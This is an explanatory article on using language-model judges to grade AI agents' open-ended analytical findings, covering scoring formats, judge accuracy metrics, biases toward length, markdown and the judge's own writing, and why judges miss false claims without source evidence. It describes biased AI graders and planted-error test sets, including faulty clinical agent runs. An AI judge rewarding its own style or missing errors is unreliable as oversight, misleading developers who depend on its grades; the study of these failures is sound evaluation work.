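# Grading AI agents' open-ended findings: single-judge bias, reference matching and panels of judges

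## What does grading an agent's open-ended findings involve?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write whole analyses as well as short answers. A user provides a spreadsheet and a goal and gets a report with numbers, charts and conclusions. Grading that report means working out which conclusions are true, which of them matter and what the report has missed. People can do this, but it takes a long time. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed an estimated 200 hours of human work to label the feedback that five models wrote on 366 student programs. Developers therefore often give the grading to a second language model, called a judge. Doubts about relying on a single judge have led researchers to two alternatives. One scores the report against a list of findings that experts annotated beforehand, and the other combines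 the verdicts of several judges.

### What an agent reports

An agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns using tools. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as calling tools, changing their environment and adapting to intermediate results. An agent that analyses data may read a table's column names, write a program that counts rows by category, run it, find an odd total and write another program to explain it. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about cryptocurrency markets, where a single question may lead to 10 to 20 tool calls.

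A finding is one analytical claim in what the agent writes, such as a pattern in a dataset or an explanation of a fault. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses, typically where objective grading criteria are hard to define. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the wording of a finding can vary. An agent analysed a staff table in which one IT manager had 76 direct reports and the other had 25. It reported this as a "3:1 workload ratio", as one man handling nearly three-quarters of the IT staff, and as a likely bottleneck. More than half of its twelve findings restated this imbalance.

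Exact-match scoring, in which a program compares the agent's answer with a stored string, cannot grade open-ended findings. It can fail even on plain numbers. Anthropic reports that the grading program for a test called CORE-Bench rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". The model's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed that and other flaws in the test and ran the model in a less restrictive setup.

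Unit tests can't grade open-ended findings either, for a different reason. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of software and checks the result, so it can grade an agent's code repair but not a paragraph of prose, which can't be run. A programmer could write a test that recounts the 76 and the 25, but would first have to guess that the agent would make a claim about those managers. Even then, the counts wouldn't settle whether the imbalance is a bottleneck.

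### A running example

Suppose an agent analyses a company's table of support tickets and reports five findings. It writes that most hardware tickets concern printers, and later that printer faults dominate the hardware category, which is the same true pattern in other words. It correctly reports that one employee's tickets are rising month by month. It wrongly reports that network tickets take the longest to close, when they close fastest. It also reports that tickets opened on a Friday wait longest for a first reply, which is true, but the people who annotated the table never noticed it.

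Their reference set, the list of annotated findings that a good report should contain, has four entries. Two are the printer pattern and the employee with rising tickets. The agent missed the other two: one technician handles a third of all tickets, and urgent tickets cluster in one office.

### What the judge receives and returns

Model judges became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Most grading still uses one of three formats.

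In **pointwise scoring**, the judge receives instructions, the user's question and a single answer, and returns a score. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote tells the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, then give a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10. *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation* (2026) used one judge to rate 260 analytical responses from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, including factual accuracy and completeness. This method needs only one call per output, but Zheng and colleagues point out that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes and may fail to separate answers of similar quality. A score of 7 out of 10 for the support-ticket report also doesn't show whether the judge noticed the false claim about network tickets.

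In **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the verdict as a function of the question and the two answers that equals 1 if the first answer is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 for a tie. Since the order of the answers can sway the verdict, Zheng and colleagues asked the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

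*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the format to complete data analyses. Users submitted their own data, two agents analysed it, and the users voted without knowing which model had written each report. Three judges later voted on 500 of the same pairs. The researchers ranked the agents by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the users' votes. The model gives each agent a strength β and sets the probability that agent A beats agent B at 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)), so two agents of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning.

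Comparisons can reveal small differences that ratings blur, but they require more judgments. Twelve agents form 66 pairs on every task, while pointwise scoring needs twelve ratings. The result is also purely relative, so if two reports both contain the false network claim, one of them can still win.

**Rubric scoring.** A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. A holistic rubric yields one overall score, while an analytic rubric yields a separate verdict on each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for analytic rubrics. The judge receives each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one does not affect the verdict on the next. For a yes-or-no criterion, it returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", along with a reason. The software adds up the weights of the criteria that the output meets, divides by the sum of all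 positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A criterion with a negative weight describes a mistake and lowers the total if the judge finds that mistake.

For the support tickets, a rubric might have one criterion of weight 2 for each of the four reference findings, and one of weight −2 for any claim the table contradicts. The agent covers two reference findings and makes one false claim, so it scores (2 + 2 − 2) / 8 = 0.25. Without the negative criterion, it would score 0.5.

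Open-ended work also needs rubrics that accept more than one method. For *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, experts wrote several valid solution paths for each requirement, and the judge applies only the criteria for the path that best fits the report.

### Grading with and without a reference

All three formats can run with or without a reference, which is an answer established in advance. A judge without one has to decide what is true from its own knowledge and the rest of the prompt, including the answer it is grading. Zheng and colleagues found that the answer being graded could mislead GPT-4. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, even though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own solution first cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution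 cut them to 3. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but it is fairly clear why a reference helps. The judge then has to compare two texts, which is usually easier than establishing the truth.

The simplest version of that comparison takes only a few lines. For the data-analysis tasks in *AgentGym2* (2026), another agent benchmark, the judge receives the question, the labelled answer and the agent's answer, and returns the single word "Correct" if the two answers are equivalent. The judges in *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026) have a much more detailed task. They receive human-annotated answers, a rubric and the full record of the agent's steps, and return a score on each dimension with a written justification.

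The distinction between a rubric and a reference is not always sharp. The rubric for ResearcherBench, which Rao and Callison-Burch used to test their software, is close to a reference set in checklist form. Experts wrote 931 criteria for the benchmark's 65 research questions, with the highest weight for core findings.

A judge can also receive the underlying data. In *A Multi-Agent Platform for Automated Enterprise Analytics and Insight Generation*, the judge checked factual claims against the raw results of the database queries. A judge with access to the ticket table could check the Friday finding against the waiting times, but a judge given only the four annotated findings would have no grounds for accepting it.

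### Measuring the judge

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For findings that are either correct or wrong, this comparison has four possible outcomes: the automated grader and the human both accept the finding, both reject it, only the grader accepts it, or only the human does.

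| | Judge approves the finding | Judge flags the finding as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding is correct** | Correct approval | False alarm |
| **Finding is wrong** | Missed error | Detected error |

Each row gives one rate:

- Error-detection rate = detected errors / (detected errors + missed errors)
- False-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct approvals)

If a judge flags both the network claim and the Friday finding, it has caught the only error, so its error-detection rate is 100%. It has also rejected one of the four correct findings, so its false-alarm rate is 25%.

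Both rates describe the judge, whereas finding recall (the share of the reference set that the output covers) and finding precision (the share of the agent's findings that match something in the reference set) describe the agent. Papers mix the two sets of terms. Zhu and colleagues use "recall" and "precision" for agents, in the sense just given. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses them for judges, and in its example of a judge that looks for safety violations, "recall" is the error-detection rate. Jain and colleagues treat "valid" as the positive label, so they call the error-detection rate the "true negative rate". They apply "precision" to the model under test, but define it as the share of its output that human experts labelled valid, without a reference set. The Friday finding would count in the agent's favour under that definition and against it under Zhu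 and colleagues' definition.

Developers often report a simpler measure, the percentage of verdicts on which the judge and people agree. If 90 of 100 findings are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with the human labels 90% of the time but detects none of the ten errors. Its false-alarm rate is also zero. Its F1 score, a standard measure that combines a classifier's own precision and recall, is even higher than its agreement rate, at about 0.95 with "correct" as the positive label. Collot and colleagues stress that F1 leaves out the true negatives, which here are the detected errors.

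In the data that Jain and colleagues labelled, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved all of it would have agreed with the experts more than 92% of the time.

Choosing between judges by raw agreement can also select the wrong one. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which violated a safety rule. One judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms; the other caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge had higher raw agreement, 90% to 85%, but the researchers prefer the first because it has higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of acceptable responses approved. Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight. A team that has to recheck every flagged response by hand might reasonably prefer the second judge, but it would need both rates to decide.

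Cohen's kappa, a common remedy, discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, so a judge that approves everything gets a kappa of zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges in the study on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. The best judge agreed with the labels 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. But kappa still depends on how common errors are in the sample, and it does not separate missed errors from false alarms.

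### Two different faults

Zhu and colleagues set out to improve the InsightBench benchmark. They criticize it for relying on a single judge model, with whatever biases that model had, and for ignoring wrong findings in its scoring, two problems that need different fixes.

The first fault is that the judge prefers the wrong things. It may reward length, polish or a familiar style over substance, and a different judge or a better prompt might help. But a disagreement between judges and people does not by itself show that the judges are wrong. Sun and colleagues found that users tended to prefer reports with more figures, while judges put more emphasis on validation and numerical consistency. Human verdicts can also be inconsistent, as about a third were when Feng and colleagues tested human evaluators on difficult pairwise comparisons.

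The second fault is that the scoring scheme does not account for errors. If the score counts only how many reference findings the report covers, the support-ticket agent gets the same grade with or without the false network claim, and would still get it with ten more false claims. Even a flawless judge would give that grade, because the scheme does not include a check for false findings. Eswaran and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem. Their judge scored reports on relevance, timeliness, depth and data consistency, but human annotators then identified seven types of error that neither those scores nor a separate check of facts and citations reliably captured. After the researchers rewrote the rubric around these types, the judge's exact scores still did not match the annotators' scores, but it reliably identified the critical failures.

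## How do a single judge's preferences distort its grades?

Researchers test a judge's preferences by changing one feature of an answer while keeping its quality as constant as they can. If the verdict changes too, the judge is rewarding something other than quality. Most studies look at the order of the answers, their length, their formatting, or whether the judge wrote one of them.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, examined all four on five judges. All the tests were pairwise comparisons. Most of the test pairs deserved a tie, so a lean in either direction counted as bias. The bias score is:

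b = share of verdicts for the answer with the feature − share of verdicts for the answer without it

Length bias runs from −1 to 1. A judge that picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, picks the shorter one in 20% and calls the rest ties has a length bias of 0.40.

| Judge | Length bias (positive favours longer) | Style bias (positive favours markdown formatting) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
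| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. All five models are now well behind the best available, so newer judges may give different numbers.

### Order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in every judge they tested, usually in favour of the first answer. The cause is uncertain, but one plausible contributor is that a language model processes text from left to right, so it has the first answer in its context when it processes the second, but not the reverse.

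Swapping the answers exposes position bias, which can be measured in more than one way. Soumik put the same answer in both positions and counted how often each judge chose the first over the second. Soumik thinks the low scores probably reflect better training since the earlier studies. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) instead measures consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same result in both orders.

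A judge can have a low bias score and still be inconsistent. If it favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, the two tendencies cancel out in the score, but its verdicts still change when the order does. Identical answers are also an easy test. The judges Zheng and colleagues tested always declared them a tie, but showed strong position bias when the answers differed. Soumik's 0.04 therefore doesn't show that order no longer matters when two reports differ.

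Swapping the order of the answers can also lower a judge's accuracy. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two orders produced different verdicts. On LLMBar, a set of questions where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%, and Llama's from 66.5% to 60.0%. Accuracy fell because a tie is always wrong on these questions, while a judge that is right in only one order would be right half the time if called once in a random order. An evaluator can still learn from a tie that the verdict depended on the order, which a single call would hide.

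### Length

A judge can mistake length for quality because longer answers are often more thorough. Zheng and colleagues tested this by padding 23 answers with repeated list items. All the judges were vulnerable to some degree, but GPT-4 was much less vulnerable than the others. The support-ticket agent similarly pads its report by describing the printer pattern twice.

Soumik paired 50 answers with versions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded to about 2.8 times the length, adding elaboration but no new facts. Three judges favoured the longer versions, while GPT-4o and Claude leaned slightly the other way. But Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts out of 50, and GPT-4o's is a difference of two. The results show that these two judges didn't share the others' bias towards length, but they are weak evidence that Claude favours brevity.

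A second test used 25 complete answers, each paired with a version cut to about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer was better, and the judges chose it 88% to 100% of the time. So they could recognise missing content, though that doesn't mean they would notice wrong content. Three of them also gave extra credit for text that added little, and none of the strategies Soumik tried reduced this bias in all the judges.

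### Formatting

To isolate the effect of formatting, Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and bullet lists. Soumik ran each pair in both orders so that position could not explain the result. Every judge preferred markdown, and all but GPT-4o preferred it strongly.

That isn't necessarily an error, because headings and lists can make a text easier to read. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two annotators are too few to show how much people in general would reward formatting, but the small number is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 97%. The test doesn't measure the effect of tables separately, and it doesn't cover tone or other aspects of style that vary between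 agents' reports.

One proposed mechanism is a halo effect, in which a single attractive feature raises the scores for unrelated qualities. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that this can happen when a judge rates one response at a time for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. If they are right, clear headings could raise the accuracy score of the support-ticket report even though its claim about network tickets is false.

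### The judge's own writing

Self-preference is harder to measure than the other biases because the judge's own answer may really be better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) sets out this and other explanations. The judge may favour familiar text or recognise its own writing. It may also favour a style that it happens to write in, in which case it prefers the style and not its own work as such.

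The familiarity explanation rests on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes how a judge may therefore grade it more highly. The article also covers "preference leakage", in which a judge rewards traces of its own style in a system that looks independent. This can happen because many developers train models on text that other models wrote.

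In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to rate summaries from 1 to 5. They then divided each rating of another source's summary by the sum of that rating and the judge's rating of its own summary. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, Claude's scaled score was 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. A score below 0.5 shows that the judge rated its own summary higher, but not that it was wrong to do so. GPT-4 also recognised its own writing better than two weaker models recognised theirs. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* notes that the evidence connecting recognition to preference is only correlational.

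*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses an outside standard to account for quality. It takes the score a judge gives its own response and subtracts a "gold" judgment, which stands in for the response's true quality. The method is only as good as those gold judgments, and human ones are expensive.

**Comparing answers of equal quality.** Yang and colleagues built a cheaper test and ran it on 20 models. It has four steps:

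1. Every model answers the same 100 questions. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers average the two scores.
2. The researchers treat two answers to a question as equally good if their averages differ by no more than 0.25.
3. Each model compares its own answer with an equally good one, in both orders. The result counts as a choice of its own answer only if the model picks that answer both times. The share of pairs in which this happens is ρ.
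4. The model then compares pairs of equally good answers by other models. The researchers designate one answer in each pair as the target, and ρ₀ is the share of pairs in which the model picks the target both times.

Self-preference is measured as β = ρ − ρ₀. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value, 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, so it tended to favour other models' answers. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no clear preference. More capable models were not generally fairer, so switching to a more capable judge does not reliably reduce the bias.

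Subtracting ρ₀ adjusts for inconsistent verdicts, but it does not cancel out a judge's general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their formula counts every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once. A judge that always picks the same answer in both orders therefore has a ρ₀ of exactly 0.5, whatever style it favours. In general, ρ₀ is half the share of outside pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times. A model that uses bullet points and favours them in anyone's work would still appear to favour itself after the subtraction.

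The same calculation shows that a β near zero does not necessarily mean a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, had a β of −0.001, with ρ and ρ₀ both at 0.007. It picked the same outside answer in both orders in only about 1.4% of pairs, so its β was near zero because it almost never made a stable choice.

The definition of equal quality also depends on two other model judges. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.66, and groupings by human experts matched the automated labels on 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. That is reasonable support, but any preference the two judges share still affects the result. If both overrate markdown, a plain answer needs better content to earn the same score. A judge that correctly prefers its own plain answer for its content would then look biased.

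A judge can favour output from models in its own family as well as its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text by having each one score its own output and the other models'. Every judge favoured its own output, with or without reference answers. In nine of the 12 pairings where one model based on Alibaba's Qwen judged another, the judge also showed a preference for the other model's output. Replacing a judge with a different model from the same family may therefore leave much of the bias in place.

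These studies mostly use short answers. On longer tasks, a model's output may be clearly worse than a person's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees. An earlier summary of the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), describes a graphic design task on which Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a simple, clean one. If a judge preferred its own output in a case like that, the mistake would be worse than favouring one of two equally good answers.

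### Does a better prompt help?

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a minimal-prompt baseline. The main results cover that baseline and four alternatives: swapping the order of the two answers, adding a five-criterion rubric, requiring step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and combining all three. The table gives each judge's agreement with human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

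| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Flash's by 7.5. Both gains remain significant after correcting for the study's 20 comparisons, but Llama's 4.5-point gain does not. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. Soumik emphasises that Flash beat the best Claude setup at about a fifteenth of the cost. The saving is better established than the lead in quality, which is only 1.5 points, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals.

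Results on one set of questions didn't carry over to another. On LLMBar, the combined method cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, while step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%. Soumik recommends telling an untested judge to reason step by step by default. That advice fits these five models, but many newer ones already reason before answering and may gain less from the instruction.

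Higher agreement also didn't mean less bias. Reasoning reduced Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But the combined method, which produced Claude's largest gain in agreement on MT-Bench, raised Claude's style bias to 0.73, an increase that an evaluator choosing a prompt by agreement alone would have missed.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives more reason to doubt elaborate prompts. It tested five methods of pointwise scoring with five models. The models graded school essays, answers to harmful requests, biology answers and records of agents trying to order DNA, all of which experts had already graded. The simplest method put the instructions and the whole rubric into one prompt. The other four had a model rewrite the rubric, checked listed items one at a time,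 split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or used software to tune the prompt.

Of the five prompting methods compared, the single prompt did best overall. Splitting the rubric into sub-criteria consistently did worse, and the rewritten and automatically tuned prompts often added noise or fitted the artificial practice data too closely. Checking items one at a time sometimes helped small models or tasks with long lists of criteria. Dev and colleagues also report that the single prompt reduced average error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders, but this is weak evidence about prompting because those graders also used single-rubric prompts and differed mainly in being smaller or specialised models.

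Yang and colleagues had more success by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choosing the answer that won on most of them. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the models with a large bias. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference at about 0.21. The result is compatible with RAND's because a prompt can reduce one bias without making the grades more accurate overall. Dev and colleagues measured distance from expert grades in pointwise scoring, while Yang and colleagues measured a single bias in pairwise comparison.

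Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's October 2026 guidance gives teams two ways to check a judge. They can score the same output repeatedly to see whether the scores are stable, and compare the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement. Google also recommends assigning different criteria to different evaluators and running at least two different models on the same output.

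### When a bias changes a ranking

Evaluators often care less about the exact score than about which agent did better. Suppose a judge's score for each report is its true quality q plus a bias b. The difference between the scores of agents A and B is then:

s_A − s_B = (q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If the bias is the same for both agents, the last term is zero and the ranking is correct. Suppose one support-ticket report deserves a 7 and another a 6.5. A harsh judge that takes a point off everything gives them 6 and 5.5, which preserves the order. If only the second report uses markdown, a judge that adds 0.8 for markdown gives them 7 and 7.3, which ranks the worse report first.

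Even a constant bias can change which reports clear a fixed pass mark, and it can erase differences at the ends of the scale. For example, a very generous judge might give two reports of different quality the maximum score of 10.

In pairwise comparison, a judge that favours whichever answer comes first by a constant amount gives neither agent a net advantage if each comes first equally often. If the evaluator always puts the new agent first, that agent gets the whole advantage.

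Formatting bias doesn't balance out in this way, because each agent has its own formatting style. If each tie counts as half a win, an answer with markdown beats the same content in plain prose at a rate of (1 + b) / 2, where b is the judge's style bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias of 0.76 gives a win rate of 88%. In the Bradley–Terry model, which converts win rates into strengths, that is a gap of ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2.0, between two agents whose findings are identical. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate is 55% and the gap is 0.2. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Using the same format is safer because it doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction.

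Length can distort a comparison between two versions of the same agent. If the new version writes longer reports without more findings, a judge like Llama may give it a higher score, while Claude may not.

Self-preference matters most when the ranking includes an agent built on the judge's own model or a closely related one. Using an unrelated judge removes the most obvious source of unequal treatment, but preference leakage can make it hard to know which models are unrelated. Combining judges from different model families helps only to the extent that their biases differ. A score correction estimated from human labels on one agent's reports works for another agent only if the judge has the same bias towards both.

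## Why does a single judge miss wrong claims?

Suppose a judge gives the support-ticket report 8 out of 10 and doesn't object to the false claim that network tickets take the longest to close. Three different problems could produce this grade, and each has a different fix. The judge may not have had the ticket table and could only guess, in which case it needs the table. It may have had the table but never looked up the closing times, in which case it needs a better checking procedure. Or it may have noticed the mistake but had to fill in a score sheet that covered only relevance, depth and clarity, in which case the sheet needs a category for accuracy.

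Jain and colleagues found that judges missed most of the invalid feedback on student programs, but an error-detection rate alone can't show which of these causes was responsible. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the judge's input at a time, or by planting an error whose location they know.

### Missing evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave a judge the same text twice, first alone and then with the material it was supposed to be consistent with, such as a source document. The model, instructions and scoring stayed the same, so any change in the verdicts came from the added material, apart from random variation between runs.

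One item came from an assistant that looks up passages before it answers. A user asked what it usually costs to build a second storey onto a house. The assistant found three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. This was wrong, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer sounded careful, though, and nothing in its wording revealed the error. In three separate runs, the judge saw only the answer and found no fault with it. When it also had the passages, it flagged the answer and cited the price range.

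The main comparison tested three judges on 1,100 claims from eleven datasets. People had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, the judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5. With it, they reached 0.775 to 0.795, and the share of supported claims they wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, which implies that the share of unsupported claims they caught also rose, from roughly 58% to 72%.

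A more expensive judge did not close the gap. The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Flash, but the best judge without the document did far worse than the worst judge with it. Kumar and colleagues caution that three judges cover a narrow range, so the result doesn't show how well a better judge could do. A stronger model may catch a wrong claim about a public fact from its training data, but that data wouldn't include the closing times in a company's private ticket table.

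A judge without evidence sometimes flags most claims, whether right or wrong. On news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones, so its flags did little to separate the two. Giving it the article improved only the false-alarm rate, which fell to 31%, while the share of errors it caught fell to about 84%. A high error-detection rate can therefore hide a lack of evidence unless the evaluator also checks the false-alarm rate.

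Checking a text for internal contradictions is no substitute for checking it against the source. When the researchers added an internal check to the judge that lacked the source, the share of marked errors it found dropped from 65% to 30%. The answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources. Likewise, nothing else in the report conflicts with the false claim about network tickets.

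The judge doesn't need the whole source, as long as it gets the relevant part. In one test, it found 91% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. With the whole source, it found 93% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Giving the judge the source for a different question increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In some tasks, adding even a correct reference answer to the source made the judge's results worse.

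These last figures are less secure than the results on the 1,100 claims. People had labelled each of those claims directly, but here a second model had to decide whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. In a larger sample of the same kind, the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under a lenient matching rule, but under a strict rule based on quoted words, the share fell slightly, from 95% to 92%.

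A judge that lacks evidence can also make an agent's work worse if the agent revises it in response to the judge's feedback. In a test of instruction following, feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while telling the model to revise without feedback raised it to 87%. That judge was unusually badly informed. In a more realistic test, the judge saw the question and the answer but not the source, and the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73% after revision. Revising without feedback lowered it to 74%, so the judge's comments did no clear extra harm in that test.

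A judge that can't see an agent's steps can miss a mistake that leaves no trace in the final answer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) studied agents that look up test results and place orders in patients' health records. It started from 193 correct runs and produced 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. In some copies, the agent ordered a drug without first checking the relevant lab result, yet gave the same final answer as in the correct run.

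The measure was paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs that the judge flags − share of their correct counterparts that it flags

A judge that flags everything gets a Δ of zero. If an error leaves the visible text unchanged, any judge has an expected Δ of zero, because it receives the same input with and without the error. The table gives the results for six judges instructed to look for errors step by step.

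| What the judge saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changed the final answer | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the data the tools returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The returned data made the biggest difference to false alarms. Tool calls show that the agent looked up a potassium level, but a judge needs the level itself to know whether the order was right. A judge of the support-ticket report would also need both the code and the output of the agent's programs. Two limitations are that all six judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that people choose planted errors more deliberately than agents make real ones. When the answer stays the same, the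 reasoning behind the first row doesn't depend on either limitation.

### Evidence that the judge doesn't check

Giving the judge the source did not always help in Kumar and colleagues' tests. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge couldn't use the evidence at that length.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called REFLECT to measure this kind of failure in research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They collected finished reports and traces, the full records of the agents' steps. For each item, they chose a type of error and where to put it, and a language model rewrote only that step or passage. The edit had to be small and plausible. In one report, the edit changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound. In another, it swapped two citation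 numbers, so each claim pointed to the wrong source.

Automatic filters removed pairs with no real change or with formatting faults. Two annotators with graduate-level training in language processing then checked every remaining pair. They kept a pair only if the edited version contained the intended error, the original did not, and the edit added no other major fault. The annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.86). The final set has 472 pairs, of which 140 concern reasoning, 132 tool use and 200 the final report. An original may contain unrelated errors, but they appear in both versions and so don't favour either.

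The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if it gives the original a strictly higher score. Of the 14 judges, GPT-OSS-120B did best on reasoning, and GPT-5.3-Codex did best on tool use and report quality.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
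| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

A judge can score under 50% without doing worse than guessing, because the benchmark counts ties as failures. It reports the share of pairs in which the original scores higher than the edited version. A judge whose scores had nothing to do with the planted error would favour each version equally often, so its expected result would be (1 − t) / 2, where t is the share of ties. If 40% of the pairs tied, that would be 30%. Ties are likely because a judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 may give both versions the same score when the change is small. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, scored 0% on reasoning errors, which almost certainly means that it gave most pairs equal scores.

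A tie is still a grading failure, since an agent that makes the error gets the same score as one that doesn't. But a tie doesn't prove that the judge overlooked the error. One edit changed "admits" to "admit", and a judge could notice that and reasonably leave the score alone. Missing evidence may also partly explain the report-quality results, because a judge that has only the report needs expert knowledge to spot the wrong selenium compound.

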